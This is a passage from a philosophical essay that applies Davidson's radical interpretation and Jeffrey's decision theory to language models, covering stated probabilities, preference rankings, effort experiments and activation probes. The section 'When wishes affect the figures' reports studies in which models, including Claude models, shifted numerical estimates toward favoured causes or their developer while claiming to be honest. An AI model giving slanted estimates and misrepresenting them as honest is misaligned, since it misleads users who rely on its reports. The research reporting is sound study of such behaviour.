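An interpreter could keep the worse reading by also changing the meaning of "freezes", and then of "ice" and "solid". But each change makes another sentence odd, and eventually the changes create more oddities than they remove. If her temperature words connect with nothing else she says, reinterpreting them creates no such oddities, and no evidence separates the readings. Davidson would say that there is then no further fact about which reading is right, and his comparison with grams and ounces fits in this case.

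### Measuring contents

Eli Dresner, a philosopher of language, has a different account of how contents and numbers are related. Decision theory describes a belief with a proposition (what the person believes) and a number (how firmly they believe it). In *Decision theory, propositional measurement, and unified interpretation* (2014), Dresner asks how the two assignments are related, treats Davidson's unified theory as a failed attempt at an answer, and proposes that both are measurements. This proposal builds on his earlier paper, *A measurement theoretic account of propositions* (2006), which models the use of propositions to describe meaning on the use of numbers to describe length.

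Carr's *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction* compares having a belief with being a fourteen-inch pizza. We assign the pizza the number 14 because longer and shorter things are related to each other as larger and smaller numbers are, not because the pizza has some mysterious connection with the number. On this view, we assign propositions, understood as sets of possible situations, to beliefs for much the same reason. Some mental states exclude others and some require others, and the sets stand in matching relations. Two beliefs that rule each other out, for instance, get sets with no situation in common.

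Carr concludes that the line between what someone believes and how firmly she believes it is partly the measurer's choice. "It probably rained in Leeds" could express an ordinary belief about a probability, or a high credence that it rained. Carr compares this to choosing whether to record a bird's speed and direction separately or to record its velocity, which combines them, when the bird is the same either way.

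This approach is attractive for Davidson's interpreter because it tells him to treat as real whatever all the rival assignments have in common. The three pairs in the litmus table give the same ranking but differ on whether s is evidence for t. If the ranking were the only fact about the speaker, there would be no fact about what she counts as evidence. That is hard to accept when we can ask her. It is better to conclude that the ranking contains too little information to settle the question.

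Dresner's account starts from Savage's decision theory, which gives unique probabilities and so avoids the trouble with c. But Savage's theory also brings back the need to sort an unknown speaker's sentences into states, outcomes and acts.

### Whether models treat evidence consistently

To interpret a language model's theoretical sentences, an experimenter needs the model's evidential relations to be steady enough to measure. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author may be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is the remark "I prefer reading social observers." Suppose a model is four times as likely to produce this remark after "My favourite author is Jane Austen" as after the same sentence about Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem, reading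 the remark first should multiply the model's odds on Austen over Shakespeare by four.

The researchers made 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories for base models from five families. They calculated the correlation between the changes that Bayes' theorem requires and the changes that occurred, both on a logarithmic scale, and called it the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters (the adjustable settings in the network), and rose steadily with model size.

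Every model changed its odds too little. On the logarithmic scale, the Qwen model's average change was a little under half of what it should have been, so evidence that ought to quadruple the odds would roughly double them. An interpreter could therefore conclude correctly that s supports t but misjudge how strongly, because two ways of measuring that support would give different answers. If the model's conditional probabilities implied that s should raise the probability of t from 0.50 to 0.80, telling the model that s is true might raise it only to about 0.67.

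In a poster on the study, Imran and colleagues describe the results as hard to reconcile with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine phrases without any grasp of meaning. The results are weaker evidence against that view than they sound. The study used the likelihood of the words as a stand-in for credence, and people who mention their taste for social observers tend to name authors like Austen, so a good predictor of text would learn the connection in both directions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which applies the coefficient to models playing games, describes it as a measure of self-consistency. A model that consistently treated red litmus as a sign of alkali could still score perfectly. The models in the 2025 study are also small by present standards, and none was trained as an assistant.

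### What stands in for the kitchen

Davidson's interpreter can look at the coffee pot along with the speaker, but an experimenter studying a language model has to decide what corresponds to the pot.

Changing the prompt changes the model's answers, but the prompt is made up of sentences that the experimenter is not yet entitled to understand. If he types "The machine has finished brewing" and the model's probability for "The coffee is ready" rises, he has observed a cause, but he has learned only that the model treats the first sentence as evidence for the second. A whole network of such relations might fit a different subject matter equally well.

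Images and tool results are more promising. A photograph of a full pot contains no words, and the reading from a thermometer the model can consult depends on the room. Quine's and Davidson's choices of cause now lead to different interpretations. If the interpreter follows Quine, the cause is whatever reaches the model's input, such as a grid of coloured dots or the characters "24". If he follows Davidson, it is the coffee or the room. He has some reason to choose the coffee if a photograph, a temperature sensor and a weighing scale under the pot all raise the probability of the same sentence, because the coffee is their common cause. He should also check how the model responds when a signal is wrong. If it lowers the sentence's probability when told that the photograph is a day old, it is treating the photograph as evidence about something other than the picture itself.

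Davidson might still not be satisfied. In his essay on Turing's test, he requires a *history* of dealing with other people and with objects, and a model that starts each conversation afresh has only the history in its training.

That history consists largely of text, which people wrote partly because of how the world was. Coffee caused people to write about coffee, and their writing shaped the model. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this may be enough to connect a model's words with the world, because its training data are "strings of text with natural histories". They draw on a view of reference that many philosophers accept for people. On this view, someone who has never met Shakespeare can refer to him because she belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024)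 says that, on their position, the question becomes whether a model belongs to our speech community.

Others think a chain of use is not enough. Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière require a model's internal states to carry information about the world and to have acquired the function of carrying it through a history of selection. Training that rewards true answers could supply such a history, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Mollo and Millière think some models meet the requirement in limited domains without human feedback. Rhee adds that a chain of use does not explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. He suggests that training turns the relations among words in people's writing into numerical relations inside the network. If so, text supplies many evidential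 relations, the part of Davidson's evidence that a model is least likely to lack.

The case against starts from the difference between words and what speakers intend by them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to what speakers intend to convey. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further. They argue that when someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", only her intention settles whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment. If she means the animal and it turns out to be a cricket bat, what she said was false, even if her listeners naturally took her to mean a cricket bat. Borrowing a word from others does not remove the need for intentions, because someone who repeats an overheard remark about a bat relies on what the first speaker intended.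 They think language models have no such intentions, so the models' sentences mean nothing, although readers can still learn from them.

Davidson would not accept a premise about whether a model has the relevant intentions, because on his method a speaker's intentions are among the things to work out. His method also offers a way to deal with the ambiguity of "bat". If the model treats the sentence as evidence that something will fly out at dusk, and not as evidence that children have been playing cricket, the interpreter has a reason to read "bat" as the animal. But this helps only if the interpreter already understands "fly" and "cricket", which leads back to the question of causes.

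Training text is an awkward cause for an interpreter to use, because it shaped the model before he arrived. He can watch a pot fill and empty, but he can't watch the centuries of coffee drinking that shaped how people use the word "coffee". At best, he could compare versions of a model trained on text up to different dates, and see which sentences change their probability after an election or an earthquake. This might work for "The president is a woman", but not for "The coffee is ready", because that sentence is about a particular pot at a particular moment, which he needs the camera to see.

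The interpreter could also assume that the model's words have their English meanings, because it learned them from English text. This is reasonable, and every experiment on models' preferences described so far relies on it. But it also decides in advance that an apparent error is a false belief rather than an unusual meaning. If a model gives red litmus no weight as evidence for "The liquid is an acid", this interpreter has to conclude that the model is mistaken about chemistry, while Davidson's interpreter could still consider whether the model means something else by "acid".

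## Adding evidence from stated probabilities, behaviour and internal states

Even a complete and consistent ranking of the drug-trial sentences fits a different pair of probability and desirability assignments for each permitted value of c. To choose among these pairs, the interpreter needs other evidence, which could be the probabilities a language model states, how much effort it spends on reaching an outcome, or its internal computations. Any of these might determine c, but only with assumptions that Davidson meant his starting point to avoid.

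### What a stated probability would settle

A single known probability determines c. If the model's stated probability of success is 0.40, c is 0.1 and the second pair is the right one. If the stated probability is off by 0.05, c will be off by about 0.03.

This ranking allows any probability of success between 0 and 1, so contradicting it takes at least two stated probabilities. If c is 0.1, the model must give delay a probability of 0.24 and failure 0.36. If it states 0.30 for delay, c would have to be 0, so no value of c fits both statements. High-stakes sentences make the test stricter. With the peace treaty and the famine on the list, a stated 0.40 is outside the permitted range and contradicts the ranking by itself.

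The interpreter is now relying on the model's number words, which he has not yet interpreted. He can test them with sentences about coin tosses, because the ranking gives these sentences the same probabilities whatever c is. If the model gives "50 per cent" as the probability of one toss landing heads and "25 per cent" as the probability of two tosses both landing heads, he has some reason to read its numbers in the ordinary way. He still has to assume that it uses them in the same way for events it has preferences about.

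### Diagnoses and the costs of error

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used stated probabilities to find out what models' decisions aim at. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of an illness and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The cases involved structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

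The researchers then looked for the losses that best explained the decisions. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. For a patient with a 30 per cent chance of being ill, diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 0.7 and ruling it out 1.2, so the best decision is to defer. With these losses, a decision-maker should rule the illness out below a probability of 12.5 per cent and diagnose it above 50 per cent. Without the probability, a decision to rule out illness is as ambiguous as the climber's choice of K1, because the model may assign a low probability to the illness or a small loss to missing it.

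The fitting method allows for noise by treating a decision as more likely when its expected cost is lower. It yields only ratios between costs, such as how many times worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to describe their own costs, for the problem in general and for particular patients. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were best under each set of costs.

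| Model | Fitted costs | Self-described, in general | Self-described, for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 24.2 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1 | 41.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3 | 54.8 | 60.4 |

The models' self-descriptions often exaggerated how much worse it was to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. The costs Llama gave for individual patients described its decisions almost as well as the fitted costs did, but for the other models the fitted costs did much better. Some of that difference is expected, because the fitted costs were chosen to match the decisions. The high scores may also overstate how much the models weighed the costs. In some of the problems a model deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral explains this without showing that the model weighed anything.

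Adding random errors of about 10 per cent to the probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5 per cent. Showing a model a probability while it was deciding had a much larger effect. When the researchers put the model's own earlier figure into the prompt, between 85 and 100 per cent of its decisions were the best ones under newly fitted costs. Those costs differed from the earlier ones, and the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost.

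In a further test, the researchers gave the models correct probabilities and predicted the benefit, assuming that only the models' beliefs would change. The correlation between predicted and actual benefits was −0.26, but it rose to 0.75 when the researchers also allowed the fitted costs to change. An interpreter who asks for a probability and a preference in the same conversation may therefore alter the desirabilities he is trying to measure.

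### Whether the reports measure credence

Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish two ideas of credence in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Many economists treat credence as a construct from a person's choices. Researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean something inside the model that helps to cause its answers. If credence is only a construct from preferences and the ranking leaves c open, there is no further fact about credence for a report to reveal. An interpreter who uses reports to settle c has to assume that there is such a fact.

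Keeling and Street examine three ways of measuring a model's confidence: asking for a figure, asking a question many times and counting the answers, and reading off the likelihood of "yes". They find none of them secure. A stated figure is one random draw from several the model might have produced. Counting answers averages out this randomness, but the result depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which exaggerates or evens out the differences between likelihoods. If the odds of "yes" are 2 to 3 at a temperature of 1, they are 4 to 9 at 0.5. The apparent probability of success then falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and the inferred c from 0.1 to about 0.04.

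They suggest using the temperature of the original training, usually 1, and drawing from all possible answers. But they see no established reason why even these frequencies should match credences. A person who is 70 per cent sure that it will rain may answer "yes" every time. A model can also answer "sure" or "probably" instead of "yes", and nobody knows how to combine a 70 per cent likelihood of "yes" with a 12 per cent likelihood of "probably". The likelihoods can also change with the wording of the question.

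These objections are stronger against treating any single answer as the credence than against treating it as an imperfect measurement, which can be judged by what else it predicts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict all the answers.

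For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder inferred a number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict which of two cases would get the higher answer to another question. They were right about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. In the best models, a single stated probability retained more than 90 per cent of this predictive power, which is good evidence that stated probabilities contain much of the information the models act on.

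This is weaker evidence about c, because the researchers set the scale of the hidden number by assuming that stated probabilities equal it on average. The model's decisions confirm which cases it finds more probable, but the exact figures come from the probabilities it states. The figures can be checked in one way, because the researchers also told models to act only above a certain probability. GPT-5.6 Terra began to act close to the specified probability, so "20 per cent" seems to mean much the same to a strong model in an instruction as in its own reports. Weaker models began to act at different probabilities depending on whether the same problem was presented as a threshold, a bet or a set of costs.

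The probabilities a model states also vary with the reasoning it writes first. When two models each reasoned about a single case several times independently, differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities. Someone who collects a ranking from thousands of fresh conversations therefore averages over somewhat different beliefs, and should average the stated probabilities in the same way.

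### When wishes affect the figures

A report helps settle c only if the model's preferences don't distort it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates moved at least somewhat towards the side that helped the good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until the figures fell on that side, while repeating that they were giving an honest estimate. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias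 towards OpenAI.

The tests described so far would miss one form of this bias. Suppose the model's real probabilities are 0.25 for success, 0.30 for delay and 0.45 for failure, but when stating them it raises each figure by 10 per cent for every unit of desirability above zero and lowers it by 10 per cent for every unit below. It will state 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36. These figures add up to 1, agree with the ranking, and all imply that c is 0.1. The interpreter will conclude that the model considers success more likely and less desirable than it really does. The coins won't expose the error either, because the model has no preference about how they land.

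To check whether the model's wishes affect its stated probabilities, the interpreter can change what depends on an event, as in the bets, without changing the evidence for it. For example, he can tell the model in one conversation that a donation will go to a good cause if the trial succeeds, and in another that it will go there if the trial fails. If the stated probability of success differs between the two, the model's wishes are affecting its reports, and he should not use them to settle c.

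### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model worked harder for outcomes in proportion to their desirability, we could determine c from its behaviour, without any number words. In the first pair for the drug trial, making sure of success is worth 6 and ruling out a delay is worth 0.86, a ratio of 7 to 1. In the second pair, they are worth 3.75 and 0.79, a ratio of less than 5 to 1. Comparing the model's effort for each outcome would then show which pair was right. Even without strict proportionality, we would expect a model to do better work for an outcome it ranks highly than for one it ranks near the bottom.

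In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this expectation with seven models. They first collected the models' choices between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting government policies. The rankings were coherent, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit.

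Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompts described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models that did not see the promises judged which piece was better. The researchers used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

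| Version expected to matter | Compared with | How often judges preferred it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Direct appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful cause | No sponsor or cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The promised outcomes made no detectable difference. The models were evidently able to do better work, since they did so in response to a direct appeal. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

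Zhou and Ackerman conclude that eliciting preferences this way does not find desires that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate animals. Their results support this conclusion for a sponsor's promise, but they don't show that the ranking fails to express what a model would rather have true, because two other explanations remain.

One possible explanation is that the models did not believe the promise. Suppose an outcome has a desirability of 10, but a model thinks that better writing would raise its probability only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The extra effort is then worth 0.01, only 0.009 more than for an outcome with a desirability of 1. The models did worse work for harmful causes, so they did not ignore what the prompts said about consequences. But developers had probably trained models to avoid the harmful causes the researchers chose, and that training could make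 models reluctant to help even if they did not believe a sponsor would pay.

The other explanation is that an assistant does not treat such a promise as a reason to work harder. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate with equal care for both. Developers train models by rewarding good answers whatever the subject, which could produce a standard of work that doesn't depend on who benefits. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish them from the view that the ranking has nothing to do with desire. It would help to ask the models how likely they thought the sponsor was to pay, or to give them tasks that bring about the outcome directly. Betley and colleagues report an exploratory result from a task that does this, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

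Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, compared several kinds of behaviour in five models. Each model chose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, then advised a user which of two to support. The ranking implied by the advice correlated with the ranking from the model's own choices at between 0.94 and 0.98. This is limited evidence of preferences, because the two questions are so similar that a model could answer both in the same way without wanting anything. All five models also refused more often to give advice that involved recipients they ranked low. These refusals are better evidence, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

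The models' preferences had no consistent effect on how well they worked. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks where the models acted as agents, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference.

Choices in games raise a different doubt, about the size of desirabilities. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences that models show in standard questionnaires with the preferences that best explain their moves in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. So even if an interpreter found the right c for a model's answers to his questions, the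 resulting desirabilities might be wrong for the same model in a game.

Together, the experiments give an interpreter reason to trust a model's ranking as a guide to its advice, but not to how hard it will work. No current experiment on effort comes close to measuring the ratios needed to determine c.

### From Davidson's interpreter to Lewis's

Davidson's interpreter works from what people do and say and from the events around them. David Lewis allowed more evidence in *Radical Interpretation*, his 1974 reply to Davidson. Lewis imagines that we know all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, and must "solve for the rest": his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean (quoted in Chalmers 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). If Karl's preferences fit both a hopeful reading and a gloomy one, Lewis's interpreter can look in Karl's brain for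 evidence that favours one of them.

Lewis did not think anyone could do this for a real person, because nobody knows enough about a brain. Chalmers points out that we know far more about a language model. Researchers can record every number in the network while it processes a sentence, change some of them and run it again. Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's problem for such systems, which is to work out a model's beliefs, goals and probabilities from its computations and the relevant facts about its environment. The long-term aim is thought logging, his term for keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

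A list of the concepts active in a network would not be enough, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be trying to cause one. To tell these apart, Chalmers draws on two common ideas about what gives an internal state its content, namely the information it carries (what in the world normally accompanies it) and its use (what it leads the system to do). Davidson's interpreter similarly looks at both the events that change a speaker's probabilities and the preferences that those probabilities help to explain.

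Many researchers look for such states with probes. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. To train one, researchers need examples for which they already know that quantity. Chalmers observes that this works for beliefs about simple worlds, such as the positions of pieces on a board, but doesn't obviously extend to goals and probabilities without independent information about them. A preference ranking can supply that information for desirability.

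### Probes for utility

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to the choices using a method like that of Mazeika and colleagues, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations. On tasks not used in training, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe trained on a separate program's representation of the text did less well, so the subject of a task does not fully explain the result.

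The researchers also changed Gemma's activations, shifting those for one task in the direction the probe had found and those for the other task in the opposite direction. The chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1 per cent with the strongest push against it to 99 per cent with the strongest push in its favour. The direction therefore helps cause the model's choices, which accurate prediction alone would not have shown.

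The probe's scores were higher for harmless replies than for harmful ones, but this reversed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. An interpreter must therefore keep the character the same throughout, because a ranking from the ordinary assistant and probabilities from a character in a story would not describe a single agent.

The probe does not determine c, because its training data already have a scale. The researchers took utilities from a statistical model of noisy choices and trained the probe to reproduce them. They also measured how much the language model favoured *doing* a task, which is only a small part of what a Jeffrey ranking covers.

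Gilg and colleagues' probe also separates true statements from false ones, giving higher scores to the true ones. Jeffrey's desirability should not behave like this, because it is close to 0 for anything the model is already sure of. "Nobody has cancer any more" is false, but it would be excellent news to most people. Gilg and colleagues presented each statement as something for the model to say or as an answer it had already given, so the probe may have measured how good a statement is to say rather than how much the model wants it to be true.

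### What a probe for credence would add

A probe for credence would give the interpreter the probability of success without asking the model for it, and so would determine c. It could also show what the model treats as evidence for what. In the litmus example, the conditional probability would show whether the model treats red paper as evidence for the other sentence, against it, or neither.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) comes nearest to this. It describes calibrated probes that estimate probabilities from a model's activations, partly because answers to prompts vary with wording and context. To estimate the probability of P given x, the method puts "Given x, P" into the model and reads the activations. Calibration means, for example, that about 80 per cent of the statements with a score of 0.8 are true. This makes a probe a good guide to the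 truth, but the model may not act as if it gave those statements a probability of 0.8.

Other evidence suggests that models can represent exact probabilities internally. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports experiments with sequences from 40 artificial random processes, each with a hidden state that an observer could estimate from the sequence so far. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities of the hidden states from the models' activations. Nobody has yet shown the same for ordinary sentences about drug trials, where there is no agreed correct probability to train a probe on.

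A credence probe would also have to avoid picking up desire. Keeling and Street note that one could predict truth from internal states that were desires if the model tended to desire what is true. The utility probe makes this a practical concern. A researcher should therefore train and test a credence probe on equal numbers of welcome truths, unwelcome truths, welcome falsehoods and unwelcome falsehoods.

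The best test would be to change the state and see how the ranking changes. In the first pair for the drug trial, "it is delayed or it succeeds" lies 45 per cent of the way up from "it is delayed" to "it succeeds". If the researcher raised the credence in success to 0.50 and lowered the credence in delay to 0.20, the combined sentence should move to 71 per cent of the way up. If the researcher changed only the desirability of success, the combined sentence should stay at 45 per cent. A state that passed this test would play the role of probability in Jeffrey's theory, and its readings would be the best available evidence about c.

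### An order of work

An experimenter should begin with the cheapest test that could show the whole reading to be wrong.

1. Check the ranking with "or", "not" and tautologies, using short sentences that the model ranks clearly apart. If "s or t" often falls outside its two parts, or a sentence and its negation often both rank above T, and rewording doesn't help, he should stop treating the ranking as a preference ranking. No later evidence can repair this.
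2. Add sentences with very high stakes, and calculate how far c can still vary. If the remaining range is narrow enough for his purpose, he can skip the next two steps.
3. Ask for probabilities in separate conversations, first for coins and then for several sentences about the trial. Each sentence that is not level with T gives its own estimate of c. If these estimates differ by more than repeated answers do, the reports and the ranking do not reflect the same credences, and he should go back to reporting a range.
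4. Change what depends on an event while keeping the evidence the same. If the stated probabilities follow the stakes, he should discard them, even if they all agreed on c.
5. Test the desirabilities on acts that bring about an outcome directly. A failure to work for a sponsor's promise is not enough to reject them. If the model is also indifferent between outcomes when it believes that it controls them, he should stop using the ranking to predict what it will do.
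6. Train probes last, because they learn from the rankings or reports that the earlier steps have checked. A probe that predicts a faulty ranking accurately has only learned its faults.

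## Whether a good fit shows that the model has beliefs and desires

Suppose a language model passes every test: its ranking meets Jeffrey's conditions, its stated probabilities all imply the same value of c, and the truth theory makes good sense of what it writes. The experimenter can then say that the model gives the success of the drug trial a probability of 0.25 and would welcome that success, but may still wonder whether the model really believes and wants anything or whether the numbers merely describe its answers. Philosophers disagree about this mainly because they disagree about what beliefs and desires are.

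### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a good enough fit settles whether the model has beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the view to Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, and explains that someone has certain beliefs and desires if her behaviour, verbal and otherwise, can suitably be interpreted as rational in light of them. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), Davidson seems to treat the rules of interpretation as a definition, so that having a belief just is being interpretable as having it under those rules. Charity, which means reading a speaker as largely consistent and largely right, is then part of the definition as well as a good way of finding out what the speaker thinks. A creature that no interpreter could read this way would have no thoughts.

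Interpretationism makes it fairly easy for a machine to have attitudes. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* discusses cases in which a language model makes up a name for something new. A library's books get their meaning from the people who wrote them, but nobody had used the new name before, so the model can't have inherited its reference from human writing. If the model intended to name the thing, that would explain the reference. An interpretationist can say that the model had this intention if the hypothesis explains its behaviour well, without claiming that the model is conscious or even intelligent.

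*AI Wellbeing* applies the idea to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and goals. One agent in a simulation by Park and colleagues (2023) started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and was then disposed to act in ways that would tend to make the party a success. A ranking of sentences is much weaker evidence than such behavior, because it consists only of answers.

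### Stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote a definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that ties belief and desire to action. Someone wants a thing if she is inclined to act in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true. She believes a thing if she is inclined to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if that thing were true. Beliefs and desires are therefore defined in terms of each other, and neither exists without dispositions to act. On this definition, a coherent ranking is evidence of beliefs and desires only if it also helps to explain what the model does. Models wrote no better when a sponsor promised an outcome they favoured, which counts somewhat against the ranking.

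One doubt is whether a program that produces text can act at all. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents are better evidence for their view. These agents divide a large task into parts, write and test code across several files, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve.

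They also give three reasons for caution: a user's prompt supplies the agent's goal, most agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order of priority. The first is weak, since people also adopt goals because someone asks them to. The third is more troubling for Davidson's method, which assumes that a single set of desirabilities explains all the choices.

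Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in the wording of a prompt makes a model behave very differently, its behaviour is hard to explain as the pursuit of any goal. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so an agent playing chess in one need not share the goals of an agent writing a poem in another. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varying outputs, and the model doesn't always say what it believes. They conclude that the evidence does not yet settle whether models have beliefs and desires.

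Either reply would change what a ranking means. If each conversation produces a new agent, a ranking collected from thousands of conversations doesn't describe any single agent. It could still be accurate, but only if the conversations differed only in the question asked. In the same way, a researcher could learn about one person by asking each of her exact duplicates a single question. If the model's one goal is to please the user, its answers about the drug trial show what it expects the user to like.

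### Fitting a description and having attitudes

Many philosophers deny that a good fit is enough to show that an agent has beliefs and desires. Bolker's theorem proves that any ranking that meets his conditions can be described by some set of probabilities and desirabilities. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg objected in 2011 that an agent whom these numbers *can* describe may not have those degrees of belief, or any others. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) accepts this point and adds that the theorem could show more than that such a description is possible only if decision theory included an account of what it is to have beliefs and desires.

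Lyle Zynda had sharpened this worry in 2000 by pointing out that belief functions that are not probabilities can represent the same preferences. One example is b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 for a contradiction to 10 for a tautology. In the drug trial, b is 3.7 for delay, 3.25 for success and 5.95 for "it is delayed or it succeeds". If b were a probability function, the last figure would be the sum of the other two, which is 6.95. To get the right ranking from b, one changes the averaging rule so that it subtracts 1 from each figure before using it as a weight:

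des(A or B) = (2.7 × (−2) + 2.25 × 6) / (2.7 + 2.25) = 1.64.

This is the same desirability as before, and the new description predicts the same preferences as the old one. The preferences alone therefore can't show that the speaker's degrees of belief add up as probabilities do.

An interpretationist can reply that the norms of decision theory determine which representation to use. Under those norms, a rational agent averages by probabilities, so those are the numbers to assign. This choice isn't arbitrary, because the two descriptions agree about the speaker. P and b rank sentences in the same order, and one can convert between them as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Zynda's example is a problem for anyone who hopes to prove from preferences that rational belief obeys the laws of probability, but much less of one for Davidson. The norms don't determine c, however, since every pair in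 that family obeys them.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that neither bets nor preferences can define degrees of belief, and proposed treating degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no definition. They imagined a Zen monk who, like Joyce's Buddhist, has no preferences but still finds some things more likely than others. In *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019), Elliott defends the opposing tradition, which goes back to Ramsey's remark that the degree of a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it.

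A language model could be like the monk. If developers trained it to call every pair of outcomes equally good, Jeffrey's formula would give no probability for any sentence. The model might still forecast the weather well and change its forecast sensibly when the air pressure fell. So the lack of a good fit is not strong evidence that a model has no beliefs, even if a good fit is evidence that it has them.

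### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue against the view that an ideal interpreter could use a representation theorem to work out a person's attitudes from the physical facts. They assume there is a fact about what the person believes. They require the theorem to single out that fact, to apply to ordinary people, and to be usable by an interpreter who doesn't already know anything about meaning or belief. They argue that every existing theorem fails at least one of these requirements, and they call the failures underdetermination, inapplicability and inaccessibility, respectively.

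In Jeffrey's theory, many pairs of probabilities and desirabilities fit the same ranking. This underdetermination is a real problem for sentences ranked at different levels, such as "it succeeds" and "it is delayed" in the drug trial. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate it with a badly chosen example. They ask whether Karla thinks it more likely that it will snow in London and her career will go well, or that it will snow in Copenhagen and her career will go well, and they say that her preferences can't determine the answer. But if she doesn't mind where it snows, the two sentences may be equally desirable, and the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in every pair that fits.

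They also show that the problem affects meaning. Suppose one probability function gives two sentences 0.6 and 0.4, another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and Karla holds a sentence true if its probability is above 0.5. She then holds the first sentence true according to one function and the second according to the other. An interpreter who chooses meanings that make her mostly right will choose different meanings in the two cases. The physical facts don't fix the threshold of 0.5 either, so he has to choose that too.

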